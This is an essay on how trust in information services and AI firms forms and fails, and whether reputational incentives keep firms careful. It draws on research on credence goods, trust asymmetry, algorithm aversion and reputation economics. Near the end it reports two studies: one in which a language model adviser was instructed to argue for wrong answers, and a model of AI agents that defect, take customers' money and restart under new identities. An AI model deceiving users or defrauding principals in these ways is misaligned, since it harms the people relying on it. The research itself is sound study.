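# Trust in information services and AI firms: how it is earned, how it is lost, and whether reputation keeps firms careful

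## What does it mean to trust an information service that has become infrastructure?

An information service is an organisation or program that people consult to learn something, such as a newspaper, an encyclopedia or a search engine. The term also covers auditors, who examine companies' accounts, and credit rating agencies, which grade how likely a borrower is to repay. Since OpenAI launched ChatGPT in late 2022, people have also turned to AI assistants, programs that answer questions and carry out tasks in response to ordinary language. Most users check very little of what they get from these services, because checking would often take as much time and knowledge as finding the answer themselves.

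This dependence exposes users to error, carelessness and deceit. A common reply is that the firms behind the services have good reason to be careful, because a business that sells information will lose customers if it loses its good reputation. Applied to AI firms, the argument is that fear of losing trust will keep them from releasing harmful systems. Whether this is true depends on what users' trust consists of, how it forms, and what happens to it once a service has become so ordinary that nobody thinks about it.

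### Trust, reliance and reputation

Suppose a woman who has just moved to a small town asks the pharmacist whether she can take a new painkiller with her blood-pressure tablets. The pharmacist says yes, and she takes both. By acting on the answer, she relies on the pharmacist. She also trusts the pharmacist if she is willing to depend on an answer she cannot fully check, expecting the pharmacist to be competent and honest. The pharmacist's reputation, which may be why she asked, is what other people in the town believe about the pharmacist's competence and conduct, based on the record they can see.

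In practice, people often rely on a service without trusting it, and a service's reputation can be better than its conduct. A neighbour who suspects the pharmacist of pushing expensive brands still shops there, because the next pharmacy is forty kilometres away. A pharmacist who has been careless about drug interactions for years may have an excellent reputation if no one ever connected customers' fainting spells with the advice.

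Most philosophers think trust is reliance plus some further factor, but they disagree about what that factor is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Trust* describes people who trust as vulnerable to the other party and as counting on that party's competence and willingness. Annette Baier distinguishes trust from reliance by how people react to failure. Someone who relies on an alarm clock can only be disappointed when it breaks, while someone who trusts can be betrayed. On this test, users of an AI assistant mostly rely on the program and trust, or distrust, the company. A wrong answer would disappoint them, but they would naturally feel betrayed if the company had known of the fault and hidden it.

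Trust is also specific to particular tasks. A person may sensibly trust a search engine to find a shop's opening hours and distrust its ranking of medical advice. The more closely one party watches and constrains the other, the less trust there is in the relationship.

Russell Hardin's account of trust closely resembles the commercial argument about reputation. He held that trustworthy people look after our interests because they want their relationship with us to continue. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects with the case of an employer who treats the women on his staff well only so that he can keep daydreaming about them. He maintains the relationship while ignoring one of their interests, because they don't know he is ignoring it. Much the same objection applies to firms. The wish to keep customers protects the interests whose neglect customers would notice, and customers of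 an information service often notice very little of it.

### Why users cannot judge most information

Economists classify goods by when buyers can learn their quality. Phillip Nelson's *Information and Consumer Behavior* (1970) distinguishes search goods, which buyers can judge before paying, from experience goods, which they can judge only by using them. Nelson's *Advertising as Information* (1974) gives the style of a dress as an example of what buyers can judge before paying. The taste of canned tuna is an example of what they can judge only through use. Michael Darby and Edi Karni's *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud* (1973) added credence goods, whose quality buyers often cannot judge even after using them, with repairs as the typical case.

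*On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists* (Dulleck and Kerschbamer, 2006) describes how expert sellers can exploit customers who cannot judge what they need. An expert can sell a customer too little (undertreatment), sell more than the customer needs (overtreatment), or charge for work that was never done (overcharging). A car owner whose engine runs again cannot tell whether it needed a new part or a small adjustment. The paper cites a Swiss study in which the average person was a third more likely to undergo one of seven major operations than a doctor or a member of a doctor's family. Doctors' families may be healthier, so the gap does not measure fraud directly, but one would expect such a gap if informed patients refuse operations that others accept.

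Most information is a credence good, because people ask for what they do not know, and judging the answer would take the knowledge they lack. A weather forecast is an exception. It is an experience good, since people can check it against the next day's weather. Many services are mixed. A driver who follows a navigation app finds out whether she arrived, but not whether there was a quicker road. A person using a search engine sees the pages it lists, but not a better page that it left out. A credit rating is even harder to judge because it is a statement about probability, so neither one default among highly rated bonds nor one repayment shows whether the rating was right.

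The classification also depends on who is asking. A programmer can run the code that an AI assistant writes to see whether it works, but if she asks about a mole on her arm, she is no better able to check the answer than any other patient.

The most likely fault in information services is probably undertreatment, which means giving a quick, low-effort answer to a question that needed careful work. A garage's customer at least knows whether the car starts, but someone who reads a wrong summary of a court ruling may never learn of the mistake.

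Dulleck and Kerschbamer show that a market can keep experts honest if customers are alike, if it is much cheaper for one expert to do both the diagnosis and the repair, and if customers can either verify which treatment they received or rely on a liability rule that protects them against an inadequate one. Verification is difficult with information services because readers see the answer and very little of the work behind it, so much depends on whether anyone can hold the firm liable. In other credence markets, societies have added institutions to keep experts honest, such as the Hippocratic Oath, warranties, and rules that stop doctors from profiting on the drugs they prescribe.

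### Trust in strangers and systems

Institutions of this kind are one of three sources of trust that the sociologist Lynne Zucker traced in *Production of Trust* (1986), a study of the American economy between 1840 and 1920. People may trust someone because earlier dealings went well, or because they share a background, such as family, religion or ethnicity. They may also trust a stranger who is backed by formal arrangements such as professional credentials, regulation or insurance. Zucker argued that immigration, internal migration and unstable businesses weakened the first two sources in that period, and that formal institutions grew to replace them.

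AI assistants are weak on all three counts. Their track record is short, and each new model partly resets it because it may behave differently from the last. They share no background with their users, although their fluency in a user's own idiom may make it feel as if they do. Accountants have licensing bodies and a long history of litigation, while the comparable arrangements for AI are recent and much less developed.

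The sociologist Niklas Luhmann, in *Trust and Power* (1979), distinguished trust in persons from trust in systems. Someone who accepts a banknote assumes that money will keep working and needs no opinion of any banker. Anthony Giddens, in *The Consequences of Modernity* (1990), wrote that modern life is full of "expert systems", bodies of technical knowledge that lay people depend on without understanding, such as those behind a building's wiring or an airline's safety. People meet these systems at what he called access points, where a doctor or a cabin crew represents the system. A bad experience at an access point can damage confidence in the whole system, and for most users an AI company's only access point is its chat window.

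Luhmann's later essay *Familiarity, Confidence, Trust* (1988) distinguishes trust from confidence. A person who trusts has considered the alternatives and accepts a risk, while a person who is confident has not considered any alternative, much as few people think about the water company before turning on the tap. Much of what surveys and companies call trust in information services may be confidence in this sense, which becomes more common as a service turns into infrastructure.

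### When a service becomes infrastructure

The standard account of how a service becomes infrastructure comes from a study of software for biologists. In *Steps Toward an Ecology of Infrastructure*, Star and Ruhleder (1996) followed the Worm Community System, a shared electronic library for about 1,400 scientists who studied a nematode worm. Over three years they interviewed and observed more than 100 biologists in 25 laboratories. They concluded that infrastructure is a relation between a technology and the people who use it, so it makes more sense to ask when something is infrastructure than what infrastructure is. A cook relies on the water system to make dinner without thinking about it, while a city planner treats it as a variable in a calculation and a plumber treats it as something to repair.

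They gave infrastructure eight features:

- **Embeddedness.** It sits inside other structures, social arrangements and technologies.
- **Transparency.** It supports a task without anyone having to assemble it afresh each time.
- **Reach.** It extends beyond a single event or a single site.
- **Learned as part of membership.** Newcomers to a group have to learn it, and established members take it for granted.
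- **Links with conventions of practice.** It shapes habits and habits shape it. Computer keyboards inherited the QWERTY layout from generations of typists.
- **Embodiment of standards.** It connects to other tools in a standardised way.
- **An installed base.** It grows on top of what already exists and inherits the limits of the older system, as optical fibres run along old railway lines.
- **Visibility on breakdown.** People notice it when the server goes down or the bridge washes out.

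The Worm Community System never became infrastructure. Although most of the biologists said they liked it, most had not signed on. Many turned to general internet tools such as Gopher and Mosaic, an early web browser. So users' approval is poor evidence that they depend on a service.

Failures are harder to notice in an information service than in a water or power supply. A wrong answer looks the same as a right one and arrives just as quickly, and if the answer is a credence good, the user may never discover the error. *Toward a New Science of AI as Cognitive Infrastructure* (2025), which applies Star and Ruhleder's eight features of infrastructure to AI, proposes studying the moments of breakdown when people briefly notice an algorithm's part in their thinking. That method should work well for outages and public scandals, but less well for ordinary errors that nobody catches. Through such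 errors, an information service can do harm for a long time without losing any trust.

### How far AI services fit the description

AI services have the reach of infrastructure. Generative AI reached close to 53% of the population within three years of its mass-market launch, faster than the personal computer or the internet, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). OpenAI announced more than a billion active users in July 2026, according to BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI says has more than 1 billion active users* (2026). By early December ChatGPT had about 1.2 billion weekly users and more than 100 million paying subscribers, or about one subscriber for every twelve weekly users, according to Faisal (2026), in *ChatGPT Passes 100 Million Paying Subscribers as OpenAI Rolls Out Dots Worldwide*. People also use ChatGPT for search, and OpenAI puts its "search-like" queries at roughly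 20% of Google's volume, as ClawBeat's *OpenAI* (2026) reported in November.

The description of AI as infrastructure fits best in Google Search, where the company has built AI into a service that people already used by habit. PC Gamer's *AI Mode has been a revelation, our biggest upgrade to Search ever* reports Google's figures of over 2.5 billion monthly users for AI Overviews, the generated summaries in its search results, and over a billion for AI Mode, its AI-based way of searching. In *Q2 2026 earnings call*, the company's chief executive, Pichai (2026), described people adopting the two as "one seamless search experience". The PC Gamer writer dislikes the summaries and keeps a browser extension installed to hide them. Many of the 2.5 billion never decided to consult an AI, so the figure measures exposure and gives little idea of how many people trust the answers.

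Estimates of how many businesses use AI vary widely with the method. FRED Blog's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026), from the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis, reported in October that more than half of businesses were paying for an AI product or service in September. The figure comes from Ramp, which handles corporate cards and bills and counts its own customers' spending. Those customers may not be representative of American businesses. Ramp's *Business Spending Report Spring 2026* (2026) compared its estimate of 50.4% for March with a US government estimate of 18.9%. Ramp's count also leaves out free tools and AI features inside other software, which lowers its estimate. At the high end, Bloomberg Government's *AI Business Boom Includes Performance Woes, Stanford Index Shows* (2026) reports that 88% of organisations used AI for at least one business purpose in 2025.

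A business can pay for a tool without building its work around it. TechInformed reported that in Ramp's summer data, the median business that had adopted AI spent $12 per employee a month on it, while the top 1% spent $7,401. A firm in that top group may well have embedded AI, in Star and Ruhleder's sense. For the median firm, losing it for a day would probably be only a nuisance.

AI assistants are also easy to replace with a rival, which is unusual for infrastructure. A household cannot switch to another water main, but a person can paste the same question into another company's assistant in seconds. The FRED Blog notes that a business can pay several providers at once. *The end of the AI honeymoon?* (Hale, 2026) reports that ChatGPT's market share had fallen below half by June 2026 as more consumers chose Google's Gemini. AI assistants as a group may therefore be turning into infrastructure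 while no single company's assistant has done so. Reputation can keep a firm careful only if five conditions hold, and one of them is that customers can leave. Leaving a stand-alone chatbot is easier than leaving AI answers inside a search engine that people open without thinking, but it may become harder for chatbots too. In December 2026 OpenAI opened Dots, an always-on agent, to paying users worldwide, and an agent that runs a person's errands in the background will be harder to replace than a chat window.

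## Is trust really harder to build than to destroy?

According to an old saying, trust comes on foot and leaves on horseback. If that is true, a firm that sells information can lose years of goodwill through one careless release, so it has a strong reason to be careful. That reason is much weaker if users forgive most failures or never notice them.

The saying that trust is harder to build than to destroy combines two claims. The first, called trust asymmetry, is that bad news lowers trust more than comparable good news raises it. The second is that people take much longer to regain trust than to lose it. Researchers have mostly tested the first claim, because a questionnaire can test it in an afternoon.

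### News from an imaginary nuclear plant

The term comes from the psychologist Paul Slovic. In *Perceived risk, trust, and democracy* (Slovic, 1993), he wrote that trust "can be destroyed in an instant by a single mishap or mistake". His evidence was a survey from April 1992, in which 103 people read 45 invented news items about a nuclear power plant. They said whether each item would raise or lower their trust in the plant's managers, and by how much. Many items came in pairs of opposites, such as good and poor record-keeping. According to the archive entry for the data, Slovic's *Role of Trust in Risk Perception and Risk Management, April 1992* (1998), respondents rated each event as though it were the only one.

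Slovic's paper gave only the share of people who chose the most extreme answers. Eiser and White (2006), in *A Psychological Approach to Understanding how Trust is Built and Lost*, examined the full data, which run from −7 for the greatest loss of trust to +7 for the greatest gain. Bad news averaged −4.73 and good news 3.07, so bad news had about one and a half times the effect. Falsified records and employees drunk on the job reduced trust the most. The good news that raised trust the most was that a local board had the authority to close the plant. Whether the plant gave money to local charities hardly mattered.

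A ratio of one and a half is a much milder asymmetry than the saying suggests. The survey also measured how people thought they would feel about hypothetical events. Because respondents considered each event separately, their answers cannot show how long trust takes to recover or how a bad event affects someone after ten good years.

### What people already believe

Most people in such studies may have already disliked nuclear power. If so, bad news about it would have impressed them partly because it confirmed their view.

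*New Information and Social Trust* (Cvetkovich, Siegrist and colleagues, 2002) reports two surveys, on the nuclear and food industries, which found that trust persisted. People who distrusted an industry still trusted it less than other people did after either good or bad news. In the nuclear survey, they also saw both good and bad news as less positive than trusting people did, and found bad news more informative than good.

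Poortinga and Pidgeon (2004), in *Trust, the Asymmetry Principle, and the Role of Prior Beliefs*, asked 396 people in Britain a similar question about genetically modified food, which most of the British public opposed. Overall, negative events again had more effect than positive ones. But people with clear views, for or against, mostly interpreted events to fit those views. Bad news outweighed good only among people with intermediate attitudes, so a real negativity bias may exist, but mainly in that group.

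If prior attitudes produce much of the asymmetry, it should shrink or reverse in an industry that people like better. Eiser and White describe a test in which participants read about the same 12 events, six good and six bad, in either the nuclear or the pharmaceutical industry. Bad news had the larger effect for nuclear power, while good news had the larger effect for pharmaceuticals. They found a similar contrast with food additives, where good news about vitamins affected people more than bad news.

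Real disasters can also move opinion less than one would expect. Shortly before the Chernobyl accident of 1986, Eiser and two colleagues posted a questionnaire on nuclear power to people living about 16 kilometres from a plant, and they questioned the same people again afterwards. Opposition grew modestly, and people's earlier attitudes still predicted their later ones very well. An accident at the local plant might have changed more minds.

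### Which kinds of news count

Slovic's items mixed single events, such as an accident at a plant in another state, with standing policies, such as careful selection and training of staff. White and Eiser (2005) separated the two in *Information Specificity and Hazard Risk Potential as Moderators of Trust Asymmetry* and found less asymmetry for policies than for events. In a follow-up study with new items about nuclear power, scored from −3 to +3, a bad event moved trust by 1.55 points and a good event by 0.83. Bad and good policies moved it about equally, by 1.68 and 1.69 points.

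Slovic's explanation was that bad news usually comes as a definite incident, while good news is indistinct. Nobody can say how many good events happen on a day when a plant runs safely. Likewise, an AI assistant's thousand correct answers are not news, but people pass around a screenshot of one absurd answer.

The effect of a mistake on trust also depends on the kind of mistake. *Marginal Trust in Risk Managers* (White and Eiser, 2006) compared managers who correctly warned of a danger, missed one, raised a false alarm or correctly said there was none. People trusted managers who took signs of danger seriously more than those who dismissed them, and this mattered more than whether the manager turned out to be right. A false alarm even raised trust when the manager openly admitted it. If this result also holds for AI assistants, sending a user to the doctor over a harmless rash should reduce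 trust less than telling someone with a dangerous rash not to worry.

Evidence from behaviour is weaker. In *Vulnerability or resilience?*, Zhu, Yao and Jiang (2023) had 286 Chinese students choose between a sure ¥10 and a gamble that paid either ¥15 or ¥8. Some students believed a lottery would decide the gamble, and others believed an anonymous partner would. After learning the outcome, they chose again. A bad result reduced their willingness to gamble more than a good result increased it, but only when they thought a person had decided it. When students read a description instead of experiencing the result, good and bad information had about equal effects. The key difference only just reached statistical significance (p = 0.050), with about 35 students in a group, so the support is weak. The result for descriptions is also hard to reconcile with Slovic's survey, where the asymmetry appeared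 even though people only read about events.

### When a machine makes the mistake

Information services now run largely on software, and people may judge a program's errors differently from a person's. *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) tested this in five studies with 2,367 participants. In the first, participants acted as university admissions officers and used data such as test scores and interview ratings to predict how well real business students had done. One group made 15 practice forecasts and learned the right answers, another watched a statistical model make them, a third did both, and a control group did neither. Everyone then chose whether their own forecasts or the model's would determine a bonus of up to $10.

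The model did better than people in every study. People's errors were 15 to 29% larger than the model's in the student task, and 90 to 97% larger in a task where they ranked American states by number of airline passengers. Yet participants who had watched the model work were less likely to bet on it than those who had not. Of the people who saw both perform, 83% saw the model do better, and they too tended to avoid it. Watching a human forecaster make larger errors did not significantly reduce people's willingness to bet on the human. The term algorithm aversion originally meant this reluctance to use an algorithm after seeing it err. Logg (2019) points out that other researchers often cite the work as if it showed how often people use algorithms in general.

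People were partly right to lose confidence in the model. In the largest study, those who had not seen it at work expected it to give the exact rank of about 30 of the 50 states, but it got only 6 right. Those who had seen it expected about 15, which was still too high but closer. Their mistake was switching to a human who got only 2 right. Participants also thought that people learn from their mistakes better than models do, which would make a machine's error seem more permanent than a person's.

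In *Toward quantifying trust dynamics*, Yang, Schemanske and Searle (2021) tracked how trust changed from one moment to the next. Seventy-five people each completed 40 trials in which they tried to recognise images they had seen earlier, with advice from an automated aid, and rated their trust as they went. A failure by the aid changed trust more than a success did. Trust fell further when the person also ended up with the wrong answer, so people were judging the aid partly by their own results. An information service may therefore lose almost no trust when it gives a wrong answer that does no harm.

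In *Asymmetric Trust Effects of Corrective AI in Expert Advisory Workflows* (2026), people also trusted a human adviser less after the adviser made errors, and were less willing to consult that adviser again. The researchers varied how an AI system stepped in to help, but this did not significantly change the penalty for errors.

### Language models begin with a lot of trust

Unlike the model in the forecasting studies, an AI assistant can argue its case. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) tested how quickly people learn whether to believe one. Participants answered 30 questions on science, logic and probability, then discussed five of them with an adviser. The adviser was a language model (GPT-4.5 in the first three experiments) instructed to argue for a particular answer. In the first four conversations it was always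 right, right half the time, or always wrong. In the fifth it always disagreed with the participant, and the researchers recorded whether it changed the participant's mind.

In the first experiment, participants learned the correct answer after every conversation. In the fifth conversation, 95% went along with the adviser that had always been right, 80% with the one that had been right half the time and 61% with the one that had always been wrong. Participants had little confidence on these questions, so some would have switched by chance. The third experiment was a harder test because the adviser argued against the answer each participant was surest of, which was correct. Among participants who got feedback, 67% gave up that answer when the adviser had a perfect record and 21% did when it had been wrong every time.

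Without feedback, the adviser's record made no difference. In the second experiment, 90% followed the adviser that had always been right and 89% followed the one that had always been wrong. In the third, the figures were 38% and 48%, but this gap in favor of the adviser that had always been wrong could easily be chance.

Most people believed the adviser from the first conversation, although the researchers had expected them to start out wary and trust it more as it proved itself. The main later change was that feedback taught some of them to stop believing it. The fourth experiment compared GPT-5 with human advisers. Among participants who disagreed with their adviser on the first question, 83% adopted the model's view, compared with 50% for a human adviser. In one comparison, a good record increased trust in the model somewhat, but the planned test found no significant gain over the first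 conversation.

So people seem to trust AI assistants from the start, before the assistants have earned it, perhaps because they have used other assistants or because they take fluent answers as a substitute for a track record. It is unclear how far this carries over to daily use, since most participants were psychology students, the conversations lasted only a minute or so, and few real assistants are instructed to give wrong answers. But the setting also made errors easier to notice than they are in ordinary life, where few people get the correct answer after every question.

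Outside the laboratory, users differ in how much hallucinations, the false statements that language models present as fact, affect their trust. In *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025), 49% of users reported no change in trust, 20% a minor fall and 31% a significant loss. One participant had become a bit suspicious but added, "I still don't use ChatGPT any less," so that loss of trust cost the firm nothing.

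### Why a reasonable user reacts strongly to one error

A strong reaction to one error need not be a bias. Suppose a user knows that a service is either careful, making an error once in 1,000 uses, or careless, making one once in 50. She cannot see which it is, and must judge by the answers. The usual tool for this is Bayes' rule, which says how to revise a belief in the light of new evidence. It is easiest to use with odds, the chance that something is true divided by the chance that it is false:

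new odds = old odds × (chance of the evidence if the service is careful ÷ chance of the evidence if it is careless)

The careless service gets 1 in 50 answers wrong and the careful one 1 in 1,000, so one error divides the odds that the service is careful by 20. A good answer is only slightly more likely from the careful service (99.9% against 98%), so it multiplies those odds by only 0.999 ÷ 0.98, or about 1.019. To cancel one error, the user needs ln 20 ÷ ln(0.999 ÷ 0.98), or about 156, good answers, which takes about a month at five questions a day.

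If users notice only one error in ten, they see an error from the careful service once in 10,000 uses and from the careless one once in 500. A noticed error still divides the odds that the service is careful by 20. But an answer that seems fine is now very weak evidence of care, because it would probably seem fine either way. A user needs about 1,575 such answers to restore the odds, which takes more than ten months at five a day. Trust in a service that is hard to check should therefore recover slowly even among sensible users.

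The effect of an error on a user's belief depends on how strong the belief was before the error. The table assumes that users notice every error. Its second column shows how many error-free uses it takes to raise the belief from 50% to each level.

| Belief that the service is careful | Faultless uses needed to get there from 50% | After one error | After two errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 5% | 0.25% |
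| 90% | 114 | 31% | 2% |
| 99% | 239 | 83% | 20% |
| 99.9% | 360 | 98% | 71% |

After one error, an undecided new user is nearly convinced that the service is careless. A user who was 99% sure that it is careful is still 83% sure after one error, and changes her mind only after a second. In both cases, each error divides the odds that the service is careful by 20. Long-standing trust survives a first failure because a long record has made those odds high, so the damage becomes visible only after the second. This would also explain why bad news had more effect on the undecided people in Poortinga and Pidgeon's survey.

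*Impact of Robot Facial-Audio Expressions on Human Robot Trust Dynamics* (2025) reports a similar pattern in an experiment with robots that made deliveries and gave information on construction-style tasks. Optimistic participants tolerated single errors, but people became less willing to hand tasks to the robot after as few as two errors. An apology from the robot helped but could not make up for poor work.

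Trust does not have to decline over time. For the undecided user, an error lowers her belief that the service is careful by about 45 percentage points and a good answer raises it by about half a point, but she should expect about 94 good answers for every error, so the two balance on average. Over a long period, she learns whether the service is careful. The careful service gives about 999 good answers for each error, far more than the 156 needed to repair the damage. The careless one gives 49, which repair less than a third of the damage before the next error.

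Bad news doesn't always carry more weight than good news, either. The weight of an event depends on how much more often good services produce it than poor ones, or the reverse. If even good services usually fail at something and poor ones almost never manage it, a single success can transform a reputation. Dietvorst and colleagues recall that critics mocked Nate Silver's election model before the 2012 American presidential election, then went quiet after it called all 50 states correctly. The same reasoning helps explain Slovic's survey. Most people assume that a nuclear plant keeps good records whether or not it is well run, so hearing that it does tells them little, whereas falsified records are a sign of deeper trouble.

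In practice, unlike in the example, users do not know the error rates and services change over time. The order of events makes no difference in the simple model, so two errors in a row count as much as two errors a year apart. A user who thinks a service may have changed should react more strongly to two errors close together, because they could mean that something has gone wrong recently.

*Trust Between AI Agents* (2026) offers some evidence that trust is harder to build than to destroy, though it tested language models rather than people. The models played a series of games with a partner that sometimes failed. The Claude Sonnet model increased its checking of the partner by 0.573 on the paper's measure after two failures in a row, but by only 0.237 after two failures spread far apart, about the same as after a single failure. Trust also recovered more slowly than it formed. The models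 may have picked up a human habit from the human writing they were trained on, so this is at most a hint about people.

Users of AI assistants are often in this position because each new model partly resets the record, so past good answers give less protection than the table suggests. Users may also hold one firm's error against AI assistants in general, and its rivals then lose trust too.

### Errors that nobody notices

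The experiments and the arithmetic both indicate that a failure lowers trust only if someone notices it. *Critical or Compliant?* (2025) tested this by giving people a model's reasoning with errors planted in it. People who spotted the error trusted the model much less, while those who missed it trusted it about as much as they trusted flawless reasoning. The best predictor of trust was whether people agreed with the model's conclusion, regardless of the quality of the argument. Omissions were the most dangerous errors because they give the reader nothing to object to. When the model left out a necessary step, people missed the error and relied heavily on the answer in 27.5% of trials, compared with 14.5% for contradictions and 13% for made-up facts.

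Missed errors can increase trust, because users count them as successes. Take the careless service again, which errs once in 50 uses, and a user who believes she would catch any error but actually catches one in ten. After 100 uses the service has made about two errors, and there is an 82% chance that she has noticed neither. In that case, if she began 50% sure that the service was careful, she is now 87% sure. If she had known how many errors she was missing, she would be only 55% sure. She became overconfident without anyone deceiving her, because she assumed she would have seen any errors.

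Jones and colleagues found something like this in their second experiment. Without feedback, people rated the always-wrong adviser as only somewhat more often wrong than the always-right one (4.0 against 3.0 on a 7-point scale), and they followed the two equally often. Even with feedback, they could not tell that a bad adviser was following instructions to mislead them rather than making honest mistakes. A user who can't tell incompetence from deceit will also find it hard to judge which failures should make her worry about the firm.

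The saying that trust is harder to build than to destroy therefore holds best for customers who are new to a service or undecided about it, catch it in a definite error and know who was at fault. It fits long-standing, satisfied customers much less well, since their trust usually survives a first failure. It fits badly when people already like an industry or are judging its policies. For credence goods, it can be close to the reverse of the truth, because people who cannot check a service's answers may come to trust a poor service quickly and keep trusting it for years. A firm can gain their trust by making fewer errors, but it can do so just as well by making errors they don't catch.

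## How can the fear of losing its reputation make a firm careful?

Careless work saves a firm money now but puts its future profit from customers at risk. The fear of losing that profit is enough to make the firm careful if the profit at risk is larger than the saving. Economists turned this idea into a formula in the early 1980s, with products such as appliances and hamburgers in mind. The formula also shows how much weaker the incentive to be careful becomes when customers catch few of the errors.

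### How much a good name has to be worth

Klein and Leffler (1981), in *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance*, asked whether customers could rely on a firm's promises if no court enforced them. They assumed that managers care only about wealth, and that customers tell one another about every broken promise, so a firm that cheats once loses all its future sales. Even then, firms in an ordinary competitive market would cheat, because competition pushes the price down to the cost of production, and a firm that makes no profit from its customers loses nothing when they leave.

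So the price has to be above cost, and Shapiro (1983), in *Premiums for High Quality Products as Returns to Reputations*, worked out how far above. Suppose a firm sells one unit in each period and customers learn its quality only after buying. Call the profit margin on an honest unit m, the saving from secretly cutting quality s, and the interest rate over one period r. A firm that cheats makes m + s once and nothing afterwards. An honest firm makes m now and m in every later period. The later payments are worth m/r today, because that sum in a bank at interest rate r would pay out m in each period for ever. Honesty therefore pays if

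m + m/r ≥ m + s, which simplifies to m ≥ r × s.

If customers notice cheating only with probability q, the firm risks losing m/r only with that probability. Honesty then pays if q × m/r ≥ s, or

m ≥ r × s ÷ q.

Suppose cheating saves $10 a unit and the interest rate is 5%. If customers always notice cheating, a margin of $0.50 a unit is enough to keep the firm honest. If they notice one time in a hundred, the firm needs a margin of $50. Klein and Leffler point out that the necessary margin may be more than the extra quality is worth to buyers, in which case firms sell only the low-quality version, a serious possibility for credence goods.

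The interest rate in the formula covers the time between purchases. At 5% a year, a firm that sells the product monthly needs a margin of about four cents to resist a $10 saving from cheating, while one whose customers buy every ten years needs $6.29. The margin also depends on how long customers take to discover the cheating. The earlier working version, Shapiro's *Premiums for High Quality Products as Rents to Reputation* (1980), shows how to include this delay. If customers buy every year but take five years to find out, the margin has to be $2.76. Most people pay for AI subscriptions monthly, which lowers the margin needed, but the weak point of these subscriptions is q, the chance that a customer notices the cheating.

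Shapiro's analysis also shows how a legal minimum standard can support reputation. A firm that cheats saves only the difference in cost between good quality and the worst quality it can legally sell. If an enforced law requires $6 of the $10 of care, cheating saves $4. With a 1% chance of being noticed, the margin needed to deter cheating then falls from $50 to $20.

High margins in such a market need not mean that firms make unusual profits overall. In Shapiro's model, a new firm must sell good products at the price of poor ones until customers learn to trust it, and the later margin only repays those early losses. In Klein and Leffler's model, firms compete by spending money they could not recover if their customers left, for example on a logo or an advertising campaign. Customers can infer from this spending that the firm expects large profits later and so has a lot to lose.

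An AI firm that loses money today can still have a strong reason to be careful if it expects large profits later. Klein and Leffler found that when demand is growing, a smaller profit margin is enough to keep a firm careful. But growth also brings in customers who have not heard about earlier failures, and a firm can gain more by cheating them.

Reputation works poorly when a firm that cheats can cheaply produce far more than it did before. At an interest rate of 5%, Klein and Leffler's condition is that cheating must not let the firm increase its output by more than 20 times the honest amount. Most manufacturers could not come close to that. Their example of a product that fails the test is money, which governments usually supply because it costs almost nothing to print. AI services lie somewhere between manufactured goods and money, since a firm can serve many more users with the same model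 but needs computers to do it.

### A launch decision in numbers

The firm in the formula chooses between honesty and cheating, but an AI firm is more likely to be deciding how much to spend on preventing failures. For example, a hypothetical firm makes a profit of $100m a month and can spend $10m a month on testing its updates. Skipping the testing for a month raises the chance of a visible failure that month by one percentage point. A failure would drive away 20% of the firm's customers for 24 months.

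A failure would cost the firm $20m a month for 24 months, or $480m. Skipping the testing adds a 1% chance of that loss, which is an expected loss of $4.8m, but saves $10m, so the firm gains by skipping it. Testing would pay only if a failure drove away at least about 42% of customers, since 1% of 42% of two years' profit ($2.4bn) is about $10m.

This calculation leaves out the harm to the public. If the failure did $5bn of damage, skipping the testing would cost society an expected $50m to save the firm $10m. The firm would still make the same decision, because harm affects that decision only by making customers leave.

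Time to market can matter more than the cost of testing. Suppose testing also delayed a new model by a month, and the model would have brought in an extra $30m in that month. Skipping the testing would then gain the firm $40m in total. Even the risk of a failure that drove away every customer for two years would not deter the firm, because a 1% chance of losing $2.4bn is an expected loss of only $24m. A firm cannot lose more than its whole business. The economist Steven Shavell found a similar limit on how well legal damages deter firms that are too small to pay for the harm they cause.

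The result also depends on how long the benefit of testing lasts. If a single $10m test would remove a fault that would otherwise stay in the product, skipping it would add $4.8m of expected loss for every month the product was on sale. After three months the expected loss would total about $14m, more than the test would have cost. Reputation therefore gives a firm more reason to fix lasting faults than to repeat expensive checks on every update.

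### The five conditions

The expected loss in this example is the product of the extra chance of a failure, the chance that people see it, the chance that they trace it to the firm, the share of customers who then leave, and the future profit that the firm cares about. If any of these is close to zero, the firm has almost no reputational incentive to be careful. Reputation can therefore keep a firm careful only if five conditions hold: people see failures, they trace them to the firm, customers can leave, the firm values its future business, and the people harmed are the firm's paying customers.

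The table starts from a more favourable case, in which a failure would drive away 60% of the invented firm's customers for two years. The expected loss from skipping a month's testing is then $14.4m, more than the $10m saved, so the firm tests. Each later row weakens one condition and keeps the others the same.

| What changes | Condition that weakens | Expected loss from skipping |
|---|---|---|
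| Nothing | None | $14.4m |
| Only one failure in four becomes public | Failures are seen | $3.6m |
| Half the time, people blame someone else | Failures are traced to the firm | $7.2m |
| Half of those who want to leave cannot | Customers can leave | $7.2m |
| Managers look only six months ahead | The firm values its future business | $3.6m |
| The victims are outsiders, and only 5% of customers leave | Those harmed are those who pay | $1.2m |

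Any one of these changes would make the firm skip the testing. Smaller changes also add up. If the chance of being seen, the chance of being traced, the share of customers who leave and the value placed on the future each fall by a fifth, the expected loss drops to $5.9m.

Fear for its reputation has more effect on a firm when customers notice its failures. Klein and Leffler assume that customers discover a product's quality by using it. Users of information services often don't, so a firm can expect to lose less from careless work.

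**Failures are traced to the firm.** If buyers cannot tell which firm made a bad product, Klein and Leffler note, the lost sales fall on the whole industry and the careless firm bears only part of them. They also assume that a firm that cheats cannot start again in the same industry under a new name. That assumption may fail for AI agents, which are programs that carry out tasks and take payments on their own. *Tempting the Agent* (Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli, 2026) models an agent that can at any moment stop serving its customers honestly, take part of the money passing through its hands, and start again with a damaged or new identity. Reputation restrains the agent if rebuilding a good name is slow and costly, but a good name also brings in more business, so there is more to steal. A deposit that the agent forfeits for misconduct makes theft less attractive, but it also makes honest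 work more expensive, which can lower the quality of that work.

The same reasoning applies less strongly to large AI companies. They cannot easily change their names, but they can retire a model with a bad record and release another.

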